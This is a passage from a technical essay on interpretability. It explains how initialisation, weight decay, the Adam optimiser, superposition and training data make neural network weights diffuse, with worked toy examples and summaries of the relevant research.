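Both weights change by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Training that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3). It reaches (1, 0) only if the first weight starts exactly 1 above the second, which almost never happens with a random start. In both cases gradient descent finds the correct setting nearest to its start. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, note that this is true of linear regression in general.

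Adding more examples, however many, would make no difference if the two neurons agreed in all of them. But one example in which only the first neuron is on, and the output should still be 1, would force the weights to (1, 0).

### Copies of a neuron

Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which in its simplest form penalises the sum of the squared weights. This penalty doesn't gather a function into as few neurons as possible.

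Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, so that it contributes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ to the output. Replace it with $k$ copies, and divide the incoming and outgoing weights of each copy by $\sqrt{k}$. Scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output equally, so the copies together contribute

$$k \cdot \frac{a}{\sqrt{k}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{k}}\,x\right) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$$

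and their squared weights add up to

$$k\left(\frac{w^2}{k} + \frac{a^2}{k}\right) = w^2 + a^2$$

The output and the penalty are the same as before. With $w = a = 2$, an input of 3 gives an output of 2 × 6 = 12, and the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. Four copies whose weights are all 1 contribute 3 each, so the output is still 12, and the penalty is still 8.

The split can also be unequal. One copy could carry 70% of the function and another 30%, as long as we scale each copy's weights by the square root of its share. The single neuron is therefore one point in a continuous range of settings with the same error and the same penalty, so neither gives gradient descent a slope towards it. Exact copies also receive identical gradients, so they remain copies. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this freedom more generally for ReLUs that switch on for the same inputs.

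Like the earlier network with three copies of each feature, the split network gains non-locality and redundancy but not multiple use. More data can't make either the split or the unsplit network fit better than the other, because both give the same output on every possible input. Weight decay can still matter in other ways. In grokking, for example, it can favour a rule over memorised answers.

### Squares and absolute values

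A penalty on absolute values would favour the single neuron in the last example. Its two weights add up to 4, while those of the four copies add up to 8. The contrast between squares and absolute values is even clearer with one equation and two weights:

$$2a + b = 2$$

| | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| $(a, b) = (0.8, 0.4)$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |

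Of all the pairs that satisfy the equation, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares and (1, 0) the smallest sum of absolute values. Starting from (1, 0), raising $b$ to 0.1 lets $a$ fall to 0.95. The square of $b$ rises by only 0.01 while the square of $a$ falls by almost 0.1, so the sum of squares falls. The sum of absolute values rises, because $b$ adds 0.1 and $a$ falls by only 0.05. Small weights add very little to a sum of squares, so minimising that sum favours using many of them.

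Gradient descent from zero also ends at (0.8, 0.4), even without a penalty. The slope for $a$ is always twice the slope for $b$, so $a$ stays twice as large as $b$.

Weight decay does not always spread a function out. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each the product of two weights in successive layers, $a = u_1v_1$ and $b = u_2v_2$. The smallest value of $u_1^2 + v_1^2$ that gives a particular $a$ is $2|a|$. Penalising the squares of the four weights is then the same as penalising $|a| + |b|$, and the best solution is (1, 0). Woodworth and colleagues mention the general form of this equivalence, in which the penalty favours sparse solutions even more as layers are added.

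Weight decay in a layered network can remove a weak route in favour of a stronger one, but it can't merge routes that are equally good. Four routes of strength 1 have the same sum of absolute strengths as one route of strength 4, so the copied neurons don't increase the weight decay penalty.

### The size of the starting weights

Woodworth and colleagues proved that gradient descent can reach either kind of solution without any penalty, depending on how large the weights are at the start. They studied a diagonal linear network, in which every input has its own route to the output. The strength of route $i$ is

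$$\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$$

and all the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value $\alpha$. Every route then has strength zero at the start, whatever $\alpha$ is. If we let $a$ and $b$ in the equation $2a + b = 2$ be the strengths of two such routes, their result gives these solutions:

| Starting weight $\alpha$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
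| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

The equation and the fit are the same in every row. Training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares when the initialization is large, and gets close to the solution that contains a zero when it is small.

This happens because a weight in this network changes at a rate proportional to its own size, since the slope of $u^2$ is $2u$, so its growth compounds. The weight behind $a$ has twice the growth rate of the weight behind $b$, so over any period its growth factor is the square of the other's. If both start at 0.01, the weight behind $a$ has to grow about 100-fold to reach 1. In that time, the weight behind $b$ grows only 10-fold, to 0.1, which gives $b$ a strength of about 0.01.

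When $u$ and $v$ start at 10, training ends before their growth can compound. The $u$ and $v$ that produce $a$ only need to reach 10.02 and 9.98, since $10.02^2 - 9.98^2 = 0.8$. Those that produce $b$ move half as far, to 10.01 and 9.99, which gives 0.4. With changes this small, the network behaves like plain linear regression. Researchers call this the kernel or lazy regime, and they use "rich regime" for training with small starting values and large relative changes.

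For any number of inputs, the strengths that training finds are those that fit the data with the smallest value of

$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}$$

When $\alpha$ is large, $z$ is small and $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, so $Q_\alpha$ ranks solutions by the sum of their squared coefficients. When $\alpha$ is tiny, $q(z)$ grows roughly like $|z|\log|z|$, and the ranking approaches the one given by the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

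The theorem assumes squared error, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), and training that ends in a perfect fit. The case of interest has far fewer examples than inputs, so many solutions fit. Woodworth and colleagues also studied starting weights that differ between routes. These differences affect the solution when the starting weights are large, but lose their influence as the weights' starting size shrinks towards zero.

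If only a few inputs matter, starting with small weights also lets the network learn from far less data. The absolute-value solution needs a number of examples that grows with the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs, while the sum-of-squares solution needs a number that grows with the total itself. But small starting weights slow training, because gradient descent makes no progress from exactly zero and very slow progress from nearby. In experiments with deep non-linear networks, standard starting sizes were right at the edge of the kernel regime. The researchers suggest that this compromise lets networks train easily and still generalise well.

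They also found that adding layers makes the sparse solution easier to reach. With two layers, the initial weights may have to be exponentially small for training to come close to it, but with three or more they need to be only polynomially small.

Increasing a network's width counteracts the effect of a small initialization. In a network that multiplies two matrices, with $k$ hidden units between them and initial outputs of typical size $\sigma$, the regime depends on $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, so a very wide network can stay in the kernel regime even when its initial outputs are tiny. The proof covers a restricted class of measurements, but experiments outside that class showed the same pattern. If an engineer widens a network without shrinking the starting weights enough to compensate, the solution may become more spread out. In these matrix models, a small initialization favours a low-rank matrix,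 which is a sum of a few rank-one matrices, but such a matrix can still have no zero entries.

The theorem partly supports the claim about scarcity. If there are enough varied examples to fix every $\beta_i$, only one solution is left and the starting weights can't affect the strengths. But they still affect the individual weights that produce each strength, however much data there is. Training keeps the product $u_iv_i$ at its starting value of $\alpha^2$, so with $\alpha = 10$ a strength of 0.8 still comes from weights of 10.02 and 9.98.

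### Sharing neurons when there are enough for all

A random start can also cause multiple use. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, showed that neurons can take on unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The usual explanation of these polysemantic neurons is that networks often have too few neurons for all their features.

The research post *Incidental polysemanticity* gives the details. The network has to copy $n$ input features to its output through $m$ hidden neurons, where $m$ is at least $n$. Exactly one feature is on at a time. The row $W_i$ lists the weights between feature $i$ and the hidden neurons, and the network uses the same weights on the way in and on the way out. When feature $i$ is on, output $j$ is therefore $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$. Training minimises

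$$\sum_i \left[ \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \|W_i\|_1 \right]$$

The first term is the error on the feature that is on, and the middle term is the error from outputs that turn on when they should be off. The last term penalises the absolute values of the hidden activations, with strength $\lambda$.

The error on the active feature pushes each of its weights up in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty pulls every non-zero weight down by the same amount. Weights above the threshold

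$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \|W_i\|^2}$$

grow, and weights below it shrink to zero. As training goes on, the threshold rises until the feature has only one neuron left. This is usually the neuron that happened to have the largest weight for the feature at the start.

Two features have the same winning neuron with probability $1/m$. If both weights have the same sign, each feature falsely turns on the other's output, and training quickly drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, there is no error to correct. For example, if dogs have a weight of 1 on a neuron and airplanes have −1, a dog gives the neuron an activation of 1. The output for dogs is then 1, and the output for airplanes is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. An airplane gives an activation of −1, which makes the output for airplanes 1 and the output for dogs 0. Both answers are correct, so both features stay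 on the neuron.

There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this formula fairly closely. It gives 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256 when there is one neuron per feature, and four when there are sixteen neurons per feature. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,000 neurons. Scarce data can't be the cause, because the network trains on every possible input.

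A commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If a dog and an airplane appear in the same input, the shared neuron's activations cancel to 0 and both outputs fail. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often occurred together. One of the researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They hadn't tested how the effect changes as features occur together more often.

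The penalty on activations is also uncommon in ordinary training. Without it, nothing in this network's hidden layer distinguishes the individual neurons, and each feature would spread over all of them. In the published version, Lecomte and colleagues identify noise in the neurons as another possible cause, so the effect doesn't depend on this penalty alone.

Since this kind of sharing arises by chance at initialization, a small change during training might undo it. The post proposes duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and training further. Each copy might then take over one of the features. This is only a suggestion, but *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports an experiment that changes the initialization itself by giving neurons a negative bias, a number added to a neuron's weighted input before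 the non-linear function. A neuron with a negative bias stays off unless the input matches its weights strongly. Without any penalty, the resulting network matched the best of those trained with a penalty on activations, both on its task and in how many neurons served a single feature.

### Adam and the neuron axes

Most language models are trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. A weight with consistently large gradients therefore moves about as far as one with consistently small gradients.

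In the example $2a + b = 2$, the gradient for $a$ is always twice that for $b$. Adam cancels this factor of two, so both weights move equally from zero and end at (0.67, 0.67), which is still more evenly spread than (0.8, 0.4). If we rotate the axes so that one points along (2, 1), only the weight on that axis has a gradient, and Adam ends at (0.8, 0.4) in the old coordinates. Plain gradient descent ends at (0.8, 0.4) with either set of axes.

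This dependence on axes may explain why activations sometimes reach extreme values in a few dimensions of a transformer's residual stream, the list of activations that every layer updates. The residual stream should have no special axes, for the same reason as word embeddings. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that a typical layer of a model with 200 million weights had 20 to 60 such dimensions out of 1,280.

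They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher if extreme values are more common. If features pointed in random directions, the kurtosis of the model's activations should be close to 3. It was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random, which shows that the extreme values lined up with the axes.

To find the cause, they replaced the model's normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike, but the effect remained. Rounding errors didn't seem to be responsible either, since models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers performed just as well as the original. That left Adam as the most likely cause, though they didn't train a model without it.

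In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a model with 12 million weights on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which treats all axes alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose past 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 without it. Adam reached the same loss in about a sixteenth of the steps. The difference in kurtosis is strong evidence that Adam causes the effect in this model, although they compared the optimizers at only one model size.

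Adam gives the axes a significance they wouldn't otherwise have, but it may not make individual dimensions easier to interpret. Extreme values on certain axes don't mean that each axis carries a single feature, and Caples and Neuhaus mention only early evidence that features line up with the extreme dimensions.

Adam can also make a solution less compact. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained a product of two matrices to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. From a small initialization, gradient descent tended to find a matrix of low rank that was close to the correct one. Adam fitted the measurements just as well but ended at a matrix of higher rank, with a relative error between 0.56 and 0.58 at every step size that gave a fit.

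Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate scaling for each weight with a single scaling shared by all, to isolate the cause, and the error fell from 0.57 to 0.20. Whether an optimiser depends on the axes predicted most of the results, but not all. Signum depends on the axes, yet it recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough. Shampoo did worse than Adam in most of the larger tests, even though it doesn't depend on the axes.

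The same happens inside attention heads, where two matrices affect the attention pattern only through their product. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started with the same products but with rotated factors. The two models stayed equivalent when trained with gradient descent. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and their products differed by 56% by the end of training.

Adam trains large models well partly because it depends on the axes, so engineers can't simply remove that dependence with a rotation. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights trained much worse with Adam after a rotation of the space of all its weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating within each layer did less harm than rotating across the whole network,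 and that image classifiers called ResNets were less sensitive to rotation. These rotations mix the weights, whereas Elhage and colleagues rotated only the activations passed between layers, which may be why their models weren't harmed.

### Intrinsic as a default

These results rule out the strongest sense of "intrinsic", that every trained network must be diffuse. In the diagonal network, a single number set at initialisation determines whether training reaches a spread solution or a nearly sparse one, even when the data and the fit are the same. Starting with a negative bias makes neurons more specific, and changing the optimiser removes the special axes of the residual stream.

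They also count against the view that diffuseness comes only from scarce data and compute. A split neuron gives the same outputs as a single one on any amount of data, and the network with shared neurons was trained on complete data and had more neurons than it needed. The evidence supports the middle reading, that standard training produces diffuse weights by default and a different initialization or training rule can change that.

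It is not known how much of the diffuseness in large language models comes from these causes. Most of the experiments used very small networks, and the language-model results concern extreme activations and the rank of matrices, which are only indirect signs of where a skill or fact is stored. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether most polysemantic neurons in real networks arise by accident during training or because the network has too few neurons for its features.

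## Superposition, or storing more features than a layer has dimensions

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions overlap. The overlap causes errors, but it also lets the layer keep features it would otherwise have to drop. Whether superposition lowers the total error depends mostly on how often the features are active.

### The toy model

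Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a small network that squeezes $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore them:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $f$ lists the values of the features, $h$ lists the hidden activations, and $b$ holds one bias per feature. Column $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$, is the direction that stands for feature $i$ in the hidden layer. The network reads a feature back by measuring how far $h$ points along that direction. Training minimises the average over all inputs of

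$$\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The inputs are artificial. Each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A computer can generate as many of these inputs as training needs.

When a layer has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number of features it stores depends on how often they are active. If they are always active, the network gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and drops the other three. If each feature is active on 20% of inputs, the layer stores the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stores all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

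A version of the network without the ReLU keeps only the $m$ most important features, no matter how rare the features are.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two features share a single dimension, with directions +1 and −1 and no bias, as dogs and airplanes did on one neuron in the earlier example:

$$h = f_1 - f_2, \qquad \hat f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

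The network reproduces the input (0.7, 0) exactly, but for (0.7, 0.5) it computes $h = 0.2$ and outputs (0.2, 0). Without the ReLU, even (0.7, 0) would be reproduced incorrectly, because the second output would be −0.7 instead of 0.

Sharing the dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are active. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. On those inputs, the two squared errors sum to 1/3 on average if active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaged over all inputs, the summed squared error is then $p^2/3$, where $p$ is the share of inputs on which each feature is active.

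The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and drop the other. The network then does best by always outputting the dropped feature's average value, which leaves an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. With $p$ at 5%, sharing gives an error of 0.0008 and dropping a feature gives 0.016, about nineteen times as much. Sharing gives the smaller error whenever $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, this limit falls to 16%, because sharing can add error to the important feature in order to represent the minor one.

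Elhage and colleagues compared the same options by calculation, and also trained networks over a range of importances and activity rates. In both cases the best setting jumped from one option to another, which they call a phase change. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found another outcome, in which both directions are about 0.71 with the same sign, so the network confuses the two features. This can happen when both features are important and often active.

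### Denser packings

Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions, which measures their overlap, is then −0.5. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.7, the numbers before the ReLU are 0.7, −0.35 and −0.35, and the ReLU correctly sets the two negative numbers to zero. But if all three features have the same value, their directions cancel and $h$ is zero, just as when no feature is active. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish these two inputs.

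In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. A feature with the value 0.7 therefore raises each neighbour by 0.22, and the ReLU does not remove positive errors. A bias of −0.22 would remove this error, but it would also lower the correct output from 0.7 to 0.48. The trained networks used a slightly negative bias and made the directions longer to compensate.

Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. They call this its capacity:

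$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each feature in the triangle has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and each in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities in a layer add up to at most $m$, so once they reach that total, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

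Elhage and colleagues call this measure dimensionality. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and found that capacities clustered at a few fractions, such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Over a wide range of activity rates, features usually formed opposite pairs, in which each feature has a capacity of 1/2. They think there is a good chance that these neat arrangements are partly peculiar to the toy model.

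Which features overlap also depends on which ones occur together. In the toy model, features that often occur together tend to be at right angles, and features that never do tend to point in opposite directions. In a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, the features within each group were nearly at right angles to one another, and the overlap was between the groups. If this also happens in language models, a researcher who studies a layer using only recipes as input might see no superposition, even if the layer holds far more features than it has dimensions.

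### How much overlap is unavoidable

In a wide layer, the overlaps can be much smaller than in a plane. Suppose that $n$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions. By the Welch bound, which dates from 1974, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For three features in a plane, this gives 0.5, which the triangle achieves. For 1,000 dimensions, it gives 0.030 with 10,000 features and 0.032 with a million. Once features greatly outnumber dimensions, adding more features hardly raises this minimum, but quadrupling the number of dimensions halves it.

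Many small overlaps can still add up to a large error. For $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, the squares of the overlaps between different features sum to at least $n(n-m)/m$. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is an average of 9 per feature. If every feature were active at once with a random value of 1 or −1, reading one of them along its own direction would give a typical error of √9 = 3, three times the size of the value. If each feature were active on one input in a thousand, the typical error would be √(9 × 0.001), or about 0.09.

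Scherlis and colleagues found an exact condition for sharing in a different toy model, with a quadratic loss and independent features that average zero. As Shi and colleagues explain, it depends on the kurtosis of the features:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i^4]}{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]^2}$$

When the features' kurtosis is above 3, the most important features each get a whole dimension, those of middling importance get a fraction of one, and the least important get none. Below 3, every feature gets either a whole dimension or none. If a feature is 1 or −1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean square and mean fourth power both equal $p$, so its kurtosis is $p/p^2 = 1/p$. This exceeds 3 if the feature is active on less than a third of inputs, and it is 20 if the feature is active on 5% of them. The threshold of 3 holds for this model's loss but may not hold for other networks.

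### From overlapping activations to diffuse weights

A neuron in the next layer that detects a feature needs a nonzero weight on every dimension in which the feature's direction has a nonzero component. Suppose the three directions in the plane are (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for questions and (−0.5, −0.87) for recipes. A neuron that detects questions then needs incoming weights of −0.5 and 0.87. With these weights, a question produces 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while each of the other two features produces −0.5, which the ReLU sets to 0. If each feature had its own dimension, the neuron's weights would be (0, 1, 0), with only one nonzero weight.

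The same thing happens to a whole matrix. Suppose that a sparse matrix $V$ would connect features in one layer to features in the next, if each had its own dimension. With feature directions $W$ in the first layer and $W'$ in the second, the network can carry out roughly the same operation with the matrix

$$W'\,V\,W^{T}$$

Each non-zero entry of $V$ becomes a rank-one matrix, which is the kind of part parameter decomposition is meant to find. If both layers have 1,000 dimensions and the feature directions have non-zero components in all of them, one connection between two features is spread over a million weights. The rank-one matrices for other connections are added to the same weights, so each weight also contributes to many connections.

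Superposition doesn't always spread a feature out, though. Two opposite features on one neuron need only one weight each. The network described so far has no ReLU on its hidden units, so its feature directions can point anywhere. Elhage and colleagues added one to a network with ten features and five neurons, and found intermediate cases. When features were active on at least half of all inputs, every neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several. When features were active on 4% of inputs or fewer, each feature had its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron represented four features. The weights of such a network are non-local and have multiple uses, but more than half of them are zero.

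### Storing a feature and computing one

Real layers also compute new features from the ones they receive, such as "a question in French" from "in French" and "is a question". In 2024, Adler and Shavit proved that computing features takes far more room than storing them. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the result applies to features that are either on or off, with only a few on at once. The number of dimensions needed to store $n$ such features grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

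Computation needs more because the weights must specify what to compute. Suppose that a network design has to be able to output $n$ combinations of this kind in any order the engineer chooses. There are $n!$ possible orders, and it takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits to specify one of them. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $m$ has on the order of $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $m$ has to grow at least as fast as

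$$\sqrt{n \log n}$$

Ignoring constant factors, computing a million outputs takes at least about 4,500 neurons, compared with about 20 dimensions to store them. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network only slightly wider than this minimum. A layer can therefore compute many more features than it has neurons, though not many more than it has weights. The lower bound applies to designs that can handle every task in the family, but a particular task may need less.

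Hänni and colleagues (2024) show how such a layer can work. Each neuron adds up a random selection of features and has a bias of −1, so it turns on when at least two of its features are on. To find out whether a text is a question in French, one averages all the neurons that receive both the "question" and "French" features. This design spreads every computed feature over many neurons. The paper also shows that all such pairs can be read from random, untrained layers, so being able to read a feature from a layer doesn't prove that the network uses it.

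### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

A mathematical construction doesn't show that gradient descent would find the same weights, so Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature would need two neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. Each neuron was used for one feature when the features were always active, but for many when each feature was active on only 0.1% of inputs.

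In one arrangement found in the weights, a neuron receives the first feature with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of −0.5, and passes its activation to the two outputs with weights of 0.5 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and only 0.25 to the first. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output when the first feature is active, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

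The network of Braun and colleagues uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, with lower error than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. This looked like another example of computation in superposition, but they suspected that the network's solution depended less on rarely active features than such computation should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low error to a side effect of the design. The network passes its inputs through random directions that overlap slightly. Training it is equivalent to fitting

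$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ adds a little of each input to the targets for the others. The network gained its advantage from this unintended mixture. When the researchers set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. The explanation isn't complete, because a solution that they built from $M$ alone gave a similar pattern of errors but did not match the trained network.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture. With squared error as the loss, the network computed half of the 100 functions and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it approximated all 100.

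An example with two features shows why the power matters. If the network drops one feature, the errors are 0 and 1. Suppose sharing gives both features an error of 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 for dropping and 1.28 for sharing, so dropping is better. With fourth powers, the total for dropping is still 1 but the total for sharing falls to 0.82, which makes sharing better.

In the network trained on fourth powers, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To check that these groups of neurons carried the features, the researchers moved one feature's activations to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output also moved to the other feature, but the outputs were about a fifth too small.

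Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but the task and the loss affect whether they do. Language models normally minimise a third loss, based on the probability they give to the next token. The dispute leaves open how much of their computation happens in superposition.

### What more data would change

Scarce data can't cause superposition in the toy model, because training can draw on unlimited examples. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition is the best solution even with infinite data, if features are rarely active. In the two-feature example, the errors for sharing and for dropping a feature depend on $p$, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change $p$.

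For this mechanism, noosphr's claim is wrong about data but partly right about compute. Extra compute could allow a wider layer, and if it had one dimension per feature, features wouldn't need to share dimensions. But language has a great many rare features, so such a layer would have to be very wide. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models know of several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens.

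Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering mostly empty lists from a few measurements, limits how many features can share a layer. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit is

$$n \approx \frac{m}{p \ln(1/p)}$$

This is about 145 features per dimension when each feature is active on one input in a thousand, and about 72,000 when each is active on one in a million. A real network may store far fewer, but the figures show how much wider a layer might have to be before sharing dimensions stopped being useful. The researchers left open whether larger models would reach that point.

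Widening a layer takes more computing power partly because an ordinary network computes every neuron on every input. If only active neurons took computing power, an engineer could replace a neuron shared by several features with one neuron per feature and use about the same amount. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

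### A noisy copy of a larger network

Elhage and colleagues suggest that trained networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the larger network, every feature has its own neuron and most weights are zero. The real network performs the same computation in fewer dimensions, with interference between features as the noise. In the earlier example, the question detector has the weights (0, 1, 0) in the larger network and (−0.5, 0.87) in the real one. If the hypothesis is right, diffuse weights are a compressed form of sparse ones.

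Several observations fit this idea. In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers have a higher share of polysemantic neurons, and they detect more specific things, such as floppy ears, which appear in fewer images than edges do. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because this layer has to distinguish uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, each of which is rare. Many neurons in the absolute-value network had one strong feature and several weak ones. Language models have similar neurons, which seem to have a clear meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations.

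These observations are weak evidence for superposition, because rotated axes and chance during training also produce polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. They also cite a finding that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those that most strongly activate a real neuron.

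Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure the size of the simulated network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. If direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

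$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four directions with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. A layer in which $F$ is twice the number of neurons would be simulating a layer twice as wide. In toy models, where the right answer is known, $F$ had a correlation of 0.94 with that answer. $F$ is less certain in language models because it relies on the autoencoder to find the right features. Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

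Bereska and colleagues also compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and found that the number of effective features did not exceed the number of neurons. They think this is probably because the inputs in such tasks lack rarely active features. noosphr's evidence, the operation tables of the grokking paper, comes from tasks of this kind. If networks trained on those tables have weights that are easy to read, that may be because their features are often active, rather than because the networks had plenty of data.

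## How the amount and coverage of training data change the weights

According to noosphr, weights are diffuse partly because networks train on too little data. In two experiments that varied a network's training data, adding more when data were scarce changed what the weights stored. In two others, the network received as much data as it could use, and its weights were still diffuse.

### Memorised examples in place of features

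The toy model of superposition can be trained on unlimited inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of examples and varied the size of the set. The network's task was to compress 10,000 equally important features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature had a 99.9% chance of being zero, so a typical example had about ten active features, and two examples had only about a 1% chance of sharing one. The researchers scaled every example to the same length.

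After a network trains on a small dataset, its feature directions are scattered irregularly, but its hidden activations for the training examples form a regular polygon, with one example at each corner. The network stores whole examples in superposition, much as other networks store features.

A smaller network shows what this does to the weights. It has one hidden dimension and three features, "in French" ($f$), "is a recipe" ($r$) and "is a question" ($q$). Its training set consists of one French recipe and one English question. Scaled to length 1, the recipe is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the question is (0, 0, 1). These weights reproduce both texts exactly:

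$$h = 0.71f + 0.71r - q$$
$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.71h), \quad \hat r = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.71h), \quad \hat q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

The recipe gives $h = 1$ and the outputs (0.71, 0.71, 0). The question gives $h = -1$ and the outputs (0, 0, 1). But a French letter, with the input (1, 0, 0), gives $h = 0.71$ and the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), which wrongly mark it as partly a recipe. "In French" and "is a recipe" share a direction only because they have always appeared together, so a positive $h$ stands for one particular text. If the training set also contained French letters and English recipes, these weights would no longer fit it.

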